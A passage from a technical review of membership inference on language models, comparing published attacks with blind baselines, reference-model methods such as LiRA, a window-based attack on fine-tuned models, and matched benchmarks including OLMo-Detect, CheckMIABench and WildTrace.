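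Maini and Suri also tested DC-PDD on Wikipedia texts from the Pile's own random split. With the same model, DC-PDD had an AUC of 0.542, compared with 0.526 for the loss. They criticize PatentMIA, the DC-PDD paper's Chinese benchmark, for the same reason, since it also separates members from non-members by date.

### Blind baselines on the published benchmarks

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, looked for such flaws in eight evaluation datasets. For each dataset, they compared the best published attack with a simple classifier that did not use the target model. The simplest classifier for WikiMIA extracts every date in a text and labels the text a member if the latest date is before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 52.3% of members, while Min-K%++, the best attack at the time, identified 43.2%. A classifier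 trained on word counts identified 94.7%.

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia, old against new | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv, old against new | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
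| arXiv, one month against the next | members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Several of these datasets came from researchers who had tried to avoid the problem. The Gutenberg set used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, so members and non-members came from the same period. But the members were added to the online library before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards, and in between the library had changed the standard text at the front of its files. For example, links that used to end in ".htm" now ended in ".html". With the formatting removed, Das and colleagues still identified 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate from the books' own words.

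The non-members in LAION-MI were captions machine-translated from other languages. The translations lacked certain characters, such as stray Russian letters, that occasionally appeared in the members. The two groups looked alike on average, but these rare characters made it possible to identify some members with confidence, which is what a test at a low false positive rate measures.

Meeus and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion. Their word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, where the most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023". On BookMIA, its AUC was 0.94, and it relied partly on how the files printed contractions such as "didn't". They counted at least ten new attacks tested on datasets of this kind.

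The lowest figures in the review were 0.596 for a set of arXiv abstracts and 0.612 for StackMIAsub, the set of old and new Stack Exchange posts. ETD, the entropy-corrected score from September 2026, averaged 0.628 on StackMIAsub, where a classifier that only counts words does nearly as well.

An attack could lose to a blind baseline, such as a word-count classifier, and still draw on real memorisation. Das and colleagues describe attacks that lose to one as worse than chance, but their classifiers learned from labelled members and non-members, and most of the attacks used no labels. Some of the margins are also tiny, such as 0.799 against 0.796. The baselines do show that the benchmarks can't distinguish an attack that draws on memorisation from one that only detects dates or formatting. The high AUCs from WikiMIA and BookMIA are therefore poor evidence that any of these methods detects training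 data.

Researchers still use such tests. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) includes an updated set called WikiMIA-24 because few other benchmarks work for closed models, but warns that the set probably has the same flaw. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it examined.

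### Which of these problems calibration can fix

Text difficulty, date shift and overlap all affect the loss, but they distort an AUC in different ways.

| Problem | Effect on the loss | Effect on the measured AUC | Can calibration fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty varies within both groups alike | adds noise | pulls it towards 0.5 | yes, with a good enough estimate |
| The two groups differ in date, topic or format | moves one group's average | usually raises it, can lower it | not reliably |
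| Non-members share wording with members | shrinks the difference that training makes | pulls it towards 0.5 | no |

Under the normal model from the section on loss, a shift between the groups can raise the AUC far more than training does. Suppose that the language model trained on neither group, that new texts are harder than old ones by 0.3 nats per token, and that losses within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. The AUC is then 0.66, although the test contains no members. Adding a real training effect of 0.02 nats per token raises it only to 0.67.

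Subtracting a reference model's loss removes the shift if that model's loss on the new texts is also 0.3 higher. That is roughly what happened with the low-overlap PubMed papers, where AUC rose by 0.274 for the loss but only 0.036 for the reference score. Duan and colleagues suggest that these papers were unusual for both models, so the two increases in loss cancelled.

A reference model with more recent training data has the opposite effect. If its loss is only 0.1 higher on the new texts, subtracting it leaves a shift of 0.2. If calibration also cuts the spread within each group to 0.2, the AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.76, although there is still nothing to detect. This probably happened in Duan and colleagues' date-shifted Wikipedia test, where the reference score reached 0.796 and the plain loss 0.680. The reference model, StableLM, was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, three years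 newer than Pythia's.

Shifts can also hide a signal. When Duan and colleagues tested the OLMo models on Reddit posts, the loss had an AUC of about 0.46, more than two standard errors below chance. They did not find the cause, but the non-members may have happened to be easier to predict.

Overlap is a different kind of problem because the model did train on the shared wording. A perfect estimate of a text's difficulty would include what the model learned from other documents. If a training document is made of common phrases, subtracting that estimate leaves almost no signal, because training on that document had almost no effect.

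Any shift between members and non-members has to be removed from the test itself. Meeus and colleagues tried sampling close to a model's training cutoff, with arXiv papers from February 2023 as members and papers from March 2023 as non-members. Their word-count classifier scored 0.534, down from 0.690 on a set with a wider date gap, and the published attacks fell to near chance. But Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely as the February papers to mention "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March. Later benchmarks match members and non-members more closely, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adds a deliberately mismatched version for comparison.

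### Weak attacks or an absent signal

An AUC near 0.5 on matched texts shows that a particular signal failed, which could mean either that the model holds no trace of its training texts or that the signal missed the trace. Duan and colleagues allowed for both explanations and wrote that stronger attacks might do better. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the loss alone mostly missed a trace that showed up clearly once they subtracted the loss of a nearly identical model.

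Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's White-Box*, argued early on that the attacks were to blame. They assumed a tester with full access to the model's weights, 10,000 known members and 10,000 known non-members. For each text, they measured how strongly training on it would change the weights in each layer, then fitted a classifier to those measurements. Its AUC was above 0.7 on Pythia models. On the 1-billion-parameter version, it identified 22% of members at a 0.5% false positive rate, compared with 0.25% for the plain loss.

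This is a much stronger result than any in MIMIR, but it depends on the same kind of split. A classifier that learns from labelled examples can learn any difference between the two groups, including one unrelated to training. The same group later warned in *CheckMIABench* that the Pile's split is not clean for models trained on deduplicated data.

Planting texts in the training data avoids doubt about the split between members and non-members. Meeus and colleagues used CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose training data contained artificial "trap" sequences, each repeated a set number of times. The non-members were unplanted sequences from the same generator.

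| Signal | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.509 | 0.538 | 0.592 |
| zlib | 0.514 | 0.537 | 0.569 |
| Min-K% | 0.509 | 0.547 | 0.626 |
| LLaMA 2 as reference | 0.542 | 0.617 | 0.704 |

Every signal in the table performed close to chance with ten copies, but all of them beat chance with 1,000, and the reference-model signal did clearly best. Part of its advantage may be specific to this test, because the reference model, LLaMA 2, had also generated the traps and so could estimate their difficulty unusually well.

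Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by training thousands of reference models. Their attacks did better than chance, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions.

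## What many reference models can detect, in pre-training and in fine-tuning

To find out whether weak attacks explained the poor results, Hayes and colleagues ran an attack under conditions that heavily favored the tester. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and attacked them with LiRA, which compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models trained with and without that text.

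Each experiment used a pool of texts from C4, a public collection of web pages, and trained every model on a random half of it. Each text was therefore a member for about half of the models. Because the split was random, members and non-members didn't differ systematically in date or topic. The reference models had the same design, training procedure and kind of data as the target. The largest training sets held 50 million texts, compared with fewer than 100,000 in earlier studies with many reference models.

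In the main experiments, each model trained for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which estimate how much data makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

### How many references are enough

Hayes and colleagues first attacked a model with 140 million parameters, trained on 7 million texts. Going from 1 to 8 reference models raised the AUC by 13.3% in relative terms, and going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%. Doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%. The AUC was 0.678 with 64 reference models, which implies about 0.56 with one and 0.63 with eight. These counts include only the reference models that had trained on the text being tested, and the attack used an equal number that had not. The later experiments used 128 reference models in total, about 64 of each kind.

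They also tested RMIA, the attack designed for testers with few references. With four references of each kind, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64 of each, LiRA did better, with an AUC of 0.678 to RMIA's 0.658. LiRA probably needs more models because it has to estimate a spread as well as an average for every text.

RMIA's comparisons with other texts made almost no difference to its AUC in a test on a 10-million-parameter model. The ratio of the target's result to the references' average did about as well, as one would expect if every candidate is compared with the same texts. At very low false positive rates, the comparisons made RMIA perform worse. With 10,000 comparison texts, the score can take only about 10,000 different values, too few to pick out the few most suspicious texts among half a million.

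An auditor who copied this method would have to pay for the target's training more than a hundred times over.

### Model size, data size and repeated passes

After one pass over the compute-optimal amount of data, no model reached an AUC of 0.7.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
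| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues scaled the data in proportion to the model, so they had expected similar results at every size. They have no firm explanation for the uneven pattern, but they suggest that small differences between training runs may matter, and that another rule for choosing the amount of data might give steadier results. Their figures for the 140-million-parameter model also vary slightly, between 0.678 and 0.683. The table is therefore poor evidence that models of around 500 million parameters are safer than smaller ones, and it can't support a forecast for much larger models.

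Once every model trained on the same 8.3 million texts, the share of members detected at a fixed false positive rate rose steadily with model size. This fits the idea of limited capacity, since a larger model has more parameters per text.

For the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million training texts and was below 0.7 with much smaller or much larger training sets. More data should weaken the trace of each text. With small sets, the AUC is probably low because a single pass over 50,000 texts is too short for the model to learn much from any of them. Duan and colleagues saw something similar in Pythia, where detection started near chance and improved over the first few thousand training steps.

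Repetition had a larger effect than any of these changes:

| Parameters | Training texts | Passes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | full set | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million | half the set | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 1 | 0.573 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 million | 500,000 | 1 | 0.604 |
| 140 million | 500,000 | 2 | 0.864 |
| 140 million | 500,000 | 3 | 0.944 |
| 140 million | 500,000 | 13 | close to 1 |

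The two 44-million-parameter models processed the same number of tokens, so the rise from 0.620 to 0.744 did not come from longer training. The second model trained on half as many texts and saw each one twice. The value in the third row is lower than the 0.68 in the previous table, although both describe one pass over 7 million texts. Hayes and colleagues attribute this difference to variation between runs and to very different learning rates.

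Removing near-duplicates from C4 hardly changed the AUC, which was 0.683 before and 0.680 after. However, the procedure removed only about 4% of the collection. A few hundred texts that the model had seen many times would also barely change an average over millions, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence that repetition exposes individual texts.

### Which members the attack finds

Hayes and colleagues also examined which members LiRA detected. Here the attack called a text a member whenever the target model's loss on it fitted the reference models trained with the text better than those trained without it. Members had a 54.3% chance of detection on average. The average was close to 50% for texts the target model saw during much of training, and higher for texts it saw near the end.

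Lesci and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pythia, but Banaei and colleagues did not in OLMo's final training stage. The effect of order therefore seems to depend on the learning rate as well as on forgetting.

The members that LiRA identified most confidently tended to be longer and to contain more unusual words. Length probably helps because averaging over more tokens reduces noise. Unusual words are less likely to occur in other training texts, so more of what the model learns about them comes from the text being tested.

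### One text, 127 copies of the model

An AUC describes the average over many texts, but copyright and privacy disputes often concern a single text. To see how stable the verdicts on individual texts were, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 texts, changing only the order of the batches. They attacked every copy with the same 128 reference models and set each copy's threshold separately to give the chosen false positive rate.

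The overall results barely changed from copy to copy, with an average AUC of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007. This is higher than in the main experiments because the training set was much smaller than the compute-optimal size. The individual verdicts were far less stable. If a share $\theta$ of the copies flags a text, two randomly chosen copies disagree about it with probability

$$2\theta(1-\theta)$$

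which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the copies are evenly split. The group treated a text's verdict as indistinguishable from a coin flip if between 52 and 75 of the 127 copies flagged it.

At a 2% false positive rate, 18.4% of members had coin-flip verdicts. Another 21.4% had a disagreement rate of at least 0.4, so the minority verdict came from more than a quarter of the copies. Among non-members, the two groups together made up 0.2%. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack detected an average of 7.3% of members, and 15.4% of those detections came from coin-flip texts. Hayes and colleagues looked for a clear example of a member flagged consistently across the copies at a 1% false positive rate, and found none for this model.

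They conclude that such detections depend on chance features of one training run and aren't reliable knowledge about the text. That conclusion is too strong for detections at a strict threshold. If half the copies flag a member at a 0.1% false positive rate, that member is flagged about 500 times as often as the average non-member. A single detection is then strong evidence of membership, unless the text is unusually prone to false alarms. Copies may also disagree because they retained different texts, depending on which texts came last in training.

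The split verdicts weaken negative results more than positive ones. A tester who clears a model because its score falls below the threshold might have concluded the opposite if the developer had shuffled the same data differently.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that, for models trained with standard protections against overfitting, LiRA's precision fell from near-perfect to much lower once the thresholds came from shadow models and members were no longer half of the candidates. The scores still ranked texts usefully, but the very top of the ranking was unstable. The paper therefore recommends using LiRA to rank texts in an audit rather than to identify a small set of members from a single run.

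Hayes and colleagues' own ranking had the same limitation. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the compute-optimal model with 140 million parameters, 287 were non-members.

### Detection without extraction

A high membership score is little evidence of what a model will reproduce. The group gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of the same 1,000 texts and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.7%. For most of the texts, members and non-members alike, the probability was below about $10^{-43}$.

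LiRA tests whether a text is more probable than it would have been without training on it, while extraction requires the text to be probable in absolute terms. Suppose training lowers the loss on a 50-token passage from 3.0 to 2.9 nats per token. The passage becomes about 150 times as probable, which LiRA might detect with many reference models, but its probability is still only about $10^{-63}$. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues could use membership signals to find extractable text in GPT-2 because they ranked passages that the model had already generated.

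This result comes from a small model after a single pass, so it doesn't show that detection and extraction remain unrelated in larger models or after many repetitions.

### How far the ceiling extends

Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks that need less compute can achieve in the same setting. Compressed size, a single reference model and altered copies all estimate the loss a text would have had if the model had not been trained on it. A large set of matched models measures that loss much more directly. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test based only on the text's average loss can beat the true likelihood ratio, which LiRA approximates.

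This gives a check on other results. If a signal that takes little compute reaches an AUC of 0.8 on a model trained for one pass over a similar amount of data per parameter, the score is more likely due to a difference between the test sets than to a better signal.

But the bound is only approximate, even for the average loss. LiRA assumes normal distributions and estimates them from a limited number of models. Its reference models were also trained on different other texts from the target, and in a different order. Banaei and colleagues avoided most of that variation by using a reference model nearly identical to the target. They reached an AUC of 0.767, though for a different target model and only for the last stage of its training.

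A tester can also use more evidence than LiRA's single number, which discards the losses of individual tokens. Attacks with access to the weights can use more than the model's outputs. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from paragraphs to test whole documents and datasets, and reports success on both pre-trained and fine-tuned models.

The normal model from the section on loss shows why combining texts helps. Suppose a signal has an AUC of 0.55 on single texts. If a tester averages its scores over 100 independent texts that are either all members or all non-members, the ratio of effect to noise grows tenfold and the AUC rises to about 0.90. The gain is smaller if the scores share errors, as scores for chapters of one book would.

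The ceiling may also be lower or higher for other models. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has nearly 1,900, so a text that appears once in its training data should leave a weaker trace. But developers sometimes repeat data they consider valuable, and repetition raised the AUC well above 0.7 in these experiments.

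### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

Fine-tuning makes training data easier to detect because the training set is usually small and the developer often passes over it several times. Each text then contributes to several updates, with few other texts in between to overwrite its effect.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B for three passes over 10,000 synthetic educational texts. Even if each text had 1,000 tokens, there would be only one token for every 280 parameters, whereas Hayes and colleagues used 20 tokens for every parameter. The model therefore has ample capacity to store details of individual texts.

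The other advantage is that the model the developer started from is often public. This base model has the target's design, tokeniser and all of its earlier training. If the fine-tuning data were private, the base model was not trained on them. A tester can subtract its loss from the target's without having to train a reference model.

The base model's weakness as a reference is that it hasn't learned the new genre, as in Mattern and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues compared the losses of the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 members and 10,000 held-out texts from the same source. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 nats per token on members and 0.331 on non-members. About 84% of the improvement on members therefore came from learning the genre, and the remaining 0.062 nats came from training on the particular text. That remainder is still almost three times the 0.0221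 nats that Banaei and colleagues measured for a single insertion during pre-training.

The improvement from learning the genre also varies greatly from token to token. In Chen and colleagues' data, 1.77% of tokens in members lay more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% in a normal distribution. The largest improvements were about equally common in members and non-members, probably because they came from technical terms that recur throughout the dataset. A few such terms can dominate a text's average and hide the smaller effect of membership.

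Members differed most clearly from non-members on tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did, where the loss rose less for members. Chen and colleagues suggest that raising the probability of the dataset's common terms lowers that of other words, but less so in texts the model was trained on. Ilić and colleagues' attack also focuses on badly predicted tokens.

### Counting windows instead of averaging

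Chen and colleagues' attack, window-based comparison, limits the influence of extreme tokens by counting how often the target beats the base model and ignoring by how much:

1. Record the loss of every token under the target and under the base model.
2. Choose a window length, such as three tokens, and slide a window of that length along the text one token at a time.
3. At each position, add up the losses within the window for each model. Count one vote for membership if the target's total is lower.
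4. Divide the votes by the number of positions.
5. Repeat with other window lengths and average the results. A high score points to a member.

In symbols, for a text of $T$ tokens and a set $W$ of window lengths, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} \frac{1}{T-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-w+1} \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1} \ell_j^{\text{target}} < \sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1} \ell_j^{\text{base}}\right]$$

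where $\ell_j$ is the loss of token $j$ under the model named above it. Two invented texts of eight tokens show the effect, with a single window length of three.

| | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Base loss minus target loss, by token | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 4.0, −0.1, −0.2, 0.1, −0.2 |
| Average improvement | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Windows won by the target | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

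The average ranks the non-member higher because of one technical term that the fine-tuned model has learned to predict. Counting windows correctly ranks the member higher, because that term can affect only the three windows that contain it.

Ordinary noise can easily outweigh a small effect of training in a very short window, but a single extreme token determines more of the votes when windows are long. Chen and colleagues found that lengths of 3 to 10 tokens worked best but that the ideal varied between datasets, so they combine several lengths, most of them short.

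Whether counting signs or averaging works better depends on how common extreme values are. If the values followed a normal distribution, a test based on signs would need about 1.6 times as many independent observations as averaging for the same power. When extreme values are as common as in their data, Chen and colleagues estimate that averaging needs two to five times as many as counting signs. These calculations treat the windows as independent, although neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so they are more useful for explaining why counting signs works better than for predicting how much better.

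The large spikes were scattered almost at random through the texts, so the windows probably help by smoothing out noise rather than by locating whole memorised passages.

Across eleven datasets, window-based comparison had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest of 13 earlier attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2%. It therefore missed about 85% of members, even though fine-tuning leaves a much stronger trace than a single pass of pre-training. Six of the eleven datasets consist of text generated by another language model, so results on private human writing may differ. The attack also requires the loss of every token from both models, whereas the usual comparison requires only two averages.

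## How the signals compare when members and non-members are matched

The accuracy figures in earlier sections come from many different models and test sets, so they can't be used to tell which signal works best. Three benchmarks published in 2026 compare the main signals on members and non-members chosen to differ as little as possible except in whether the model was trained on them. *OLMo-Detect* covers the most signals. CheckMIABench, by Wang and colleagues, has the cleanest split of pre-training text. *WildTrace* covers post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant.

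### How OLMo-Detect matches its texts

*OLMo-Detect*, from October 2026, tests OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Their developer published the data for all three training stages: pre-training on trillions of tokens, mostly web pages; mid-training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture; and post-training on conversations, rated answers and problems. Banaei and colleagues re-ran the mid-training stage with planted documents. All the models tested in *OLMo-Detect* had finished post-training, so any trace of pre-training text had to survive the two later stages.

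The benchmark draws on nine parts of this data, which its makers call domains. For each one, they built the two groups as follows:

1. Take candidate non-members from the same source as the training data, using either a held-out split or material that the developer left unused.
2. If the developer kept only texts above a quality threshold, take non-members from just below it and members from just above it. For web pages, the average quality scores were 0.01809 and 0.01811.
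3. Discard a candidate non-member if at least 20% of its 13-word sequences occur in the training data. The overlap that remained averaged 5.3%.
4. From a large pool of training texts, select as many members as there are non-members, with nearly the same total length. Swap texts in and out, up to 10 million times, to bring the word frequencies and any known dates as close as possible.

A classifier that uses only word counts then has an average AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain. Duan and colleagues' filter for MIMIR allowed up to 80% overlap.

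The swapping in step 4 equalises the word frequencies that the blind classifier relies on, so the classifier is not a fully independent check. The overlap filter also applies only to non-members, a flaw that Wang and colleagues criticise in MIMIR. The model may therefore predict members better partly because it learned from similar texts elsewhere in the training data. A classifier that counts single words could miss this difference.

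### Accuracy on the matched texts

The table gives AUCs averaged over the four model sizes. The overall figure weights the three stages equally.

| Signal | All stages | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| DC-PDD | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Min-K% | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Lowercase | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
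| Neighbours | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The ranking of the top signals is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for zlib (0.67 to 0.70) and DC-PDD (0.65 to 0.68) overlap. Neighbours and Min-K%++ clearly perform worse. At a 5% false positive rate, zlib identified 28% of members overall.

On pre-training text alone, DC-PDD scores highest at 0.61, and zlib beats perplexity by only 0.03. Most of zlib's lead over perplexity must come from program code and web pages about mathematics, because the two tied at 0.64 on general web pages and scored 0.50 and 0.48 on academic papers. DC-PDD had an advantage because its cap on token values was tuned separately for each model size, using a tenth of the texts, whereas zlib and perplexity have nothing to tune.

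None of the 15 unsupervised methods in the benchmark uses a reference model. The benchmark assumes that the tester can access only the target model, so it leaves out the GPT-2 study's comparison with a smaller model and SPV-MIA, which trains its own reference model. The ranking therefore doesn't show how zlib compares with using a good reference model, which did best in several earlier tests.

Four of the other methods use the model's answers instead of the text's likelihood. They ask the model to complete a text or pick it out from paraphrases, or they compare several of its answers. Their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, so they are unlikely to help people test closed models that don't return log-probabilities.

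Labelled examples added little as well. The best supervised method, a version of the CAMIA attack, learns to combine many statistics about how the loss changes through a text. It scored 0.68 when trained on examples from the same domain as the test, no better than zlib, and 0.61 when trained on the other eight domains.

### Which kinds of text are easiest to detect

Maths problems raise the overall averages. The next table gives the mean AUC of the methods that scored at least 0.60 overall. The last column shows how often, on average, a member occurred in the training data.

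| Data | Stage | AUC | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | pre-training | 0.62 | 9.0 |
| Academic papers | pre-training | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Web pages about mathematics | pre-training | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Python code | pre-training | 0.59 | 1.0 |
| Java code | pre-training | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | mid-training | 0.88 | 6.0 |
| Mathematics forum | mid-training | 0.61 | 6.0 |
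| Programming forum | mid-training | 0.61 | 6.0 |
| Multilingual instructions | post-training | 0.59 | 2.1 |
| Chatbot conversations | post-training | 0.62 | 2.0 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | post-training | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K with worked examples in front | post-training | 0.90 | 1.3 |
| MATH problems with worked examples in front | post-training | 0.74 | 1.5 |

GSM8K makes up half of the mid-training score, and the two sets with worked examples make up a third of the post-training score. Together, the three sets account for 28% of the overall average. Without them, the averages for the three stages are close, at 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. The Java figure is less reliable than the others because the test had only 50 members and 50 non-members, which gives a single AUC a standard error of about 0.06.

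Mathematical content alone doesn't explain the high scores, since the mathematics forum and web pages on mathematics are about as hard to detect as other text. *OLMo-Detect* also rules out duplication, because web pages with nine copies each were harder to detect than MATH problems with 1.5 copies.

But the count of copies misses some exposure, because adding worked examples in front of the same question makes it a different text. The GSM8K problems used in post-training come from the same training set that the models had already seen in mid-training. Their AUC of 0.90 is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning, the post-training method that used them, leaves a strong trace. The format may also raise the AUC. GSM8K problems are short and alike, so their difficulty probably varies less than that of web pages, and a small drop in loss stands out more.

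ReCaLL puts unseen texts in front of the candidate text and assumes that this lowers the likelihood of members more than that of non-members. Its AUC on GSM8K was 0.10, far below chance, because the unseen problems worked as examples of the format and made the members easier to predict.

### Model size and other model families

The average AUC across the unsupervised methods was 0.56 for the 1B model, 0.58 for 7B, 0.60 for 13B and 0.61 for 32B. For zlib, it was 0.63, 0.67, 0.70 and 0.72 at the same sizes. The researchers conclude that detection may not keep getting easier as models grow.

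Repetition could explain part of this pattern. The 1B model was trained on the GSM8K training set once during mid-training. The 7B model averages the weights of three runs that each included it once. The 13B and 32B models each average four runs, three of which included it twice and one four times. Repetition therefore increased up to 13B and then stayed the same at 32B, and the AUCs also rose little between those two sizes. There was also little room for improvement on GSM8K at 32B, where zlib scored 0.99.

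On pre-training text, the average over all methods did not plateau as model size increased. From the smallest model to the largest, it was 0.54, 0.54, 0.55 and 0.57, with the biggest increase at 32B. The 32B model was trained for about one and a half passes over the pre-training data, while the two smallest were trained for one, so its size may not be the reason for the increase.

The results were similar on other models. On SmolLM2 1.7B and two models from the DCLM project, the five best methods had AUCs within 0.04 of those for the OLMo 2 model of similar size. These tests used web pages or web maths that the model had trained on. Only GSM8K could be tested on the newer OLMo 3, where zlib scored 0.98 with 7 billion parameters and 1.00 with 32 billion.

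### The same test without the matching

To measure the effect of matching, the makers built a second version that kept the same non-members but replaced the members with randomly chosen training texts, matching only the number of texts and their total length. This version covers seven of the nine domains. It omits GSM8K and the reinforcement-learning problems because random selection hardly changed their word frequencies.

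On web pages about mathematics, the members' average date moved from October 2019 to October 2011, and the difference in word frequencies between members and non-members nearly tripled. With every signal computed on the same texts and models, AUC rose by 0.29 for perplexity and 0.23 for Min-K%, but fell by 0.30 for lowercasing and by 0.31 for zlib, which ended well below chance.

Perplexity and zlib would move in opposite directions if the new members were easier to predict but compressed to much smaller sizes. Suppose a typical new member has a loss of 2.0 and compresses to 200 bytes, while a typical non-member has a loss of 2.5 and compresses to 400. Perplexity ranks the member correctly. The zlib scores are 0.010 for the member and 0.006 for the non-member, so zlib ranks the non-member as more likely to be a member.

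Every method's AUC changed significantly in at least three of the seven domains, and most methods had both increases and decreases. A mismatched benchmark can therefore make a signal look better or worse and can reverse the ranking of two signals, so subtracting a standard amount from each AUC would not correct the results. The neighbour method's AUC never changed by more than 0.12, perhaps because the method compares each text with altered copies of itself.

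### CheckMIABench: before and after a checkpoint

In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues avoid searching for matching texts by using a checkpoint saved partway through the first pass over the training data. Texts the model was trained on before the checkpoint are members, and texts it was trained on only afterward are non-members. Developers usually shuffle the data before training, so both groups come from the same distribution.

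For Pythia, the group used the checkpoint at step 97,000, just before the end of the first pass over the deduplicated Pile, and took non-members from the next 1,500 steps. For OLMo 7B, which predates OLMo 2, they used the checkpoint at step 400,000 and took non-members from steps 401,000 to 452,000. Deduplication came before the shuffle, so it affected members and non-members alike. Four kinds of blind classifier, each trained on thousands of labelled texts, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505.

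Each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so the standard error is again about 0.013.

| Signal | Pythia 70M | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.506 | 0.505 |
| zlib | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Min-K% | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.489 | 0.504 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.496 | 0.498 | 0.489 | 0.490 |
| ReCaLL | 0.490 | 0.487 | 0.498 | 0.521 |

None of these results differs clearly from guessing. The loss signal scores slightly above 0.5 on Pythia, but its score does not improve with model size. Memorisation should increase with size, so the small excess more likely reflects a chance difference in difficulty between the member and non-member samples.

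The MoPe attack measures how much the loss rises when the tester adds random noise to the model's weights. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 2.5% of members on the smallest Pythia model, the highest share of any attack tested. Its advantage disappeared on larger models, where a real trace of membership should be stronger.

The test is so small that it could easily miss a signal as weak as the AUC of 0.519 that Banaei and colleagues measured for the raw loss. The texts are also drawn at random from the whole corpus, so a few detectable kinds of text could go unnoticed.

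These results are lower than the pre-training scores in *OLMo-Detect*, where perplexity scored 0.56 and zlib 0.59. The models and texts differ, so the gap can't be attributed to a single cause. The one-sided overlap filter and the repeated web pages in *OLMo-Detect* may each have raised its scores. Wang and colleagues did not remove non-members that resemble training text, which makes their test harder and closer to an ordinary membership question.

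The checkpoint method works only when the developer has published the training data, its exact order and a suitable checkpoint. It also tests a partly trained model, so it doesn't measure how much of the trace left by the data remains in the finished model.

### WildTrace: data from post-training

*WildTrace*, also from October 2026, tests whether a tester can detect post-training data at a realistic scale. Its makers set aside the non-members first and then trained the models themselves. They started from versions of Olmo 3 7B and used three methods:

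- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate given answers. The training set had 2.15 million question-and-answer pairs, and the model made two passes over it.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a worse one. The training set had 260,000 pairs of answers.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. The training set had 170,000 questions.

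Each method has its own test set, with 250 members and 250 non-members for each of four tasks: maths, code, following instructions and general questions. The best of nine blind classifiers averaged 0.52 or 0.53. Picking the best of nine tends to raise the score, so this is close to chance.

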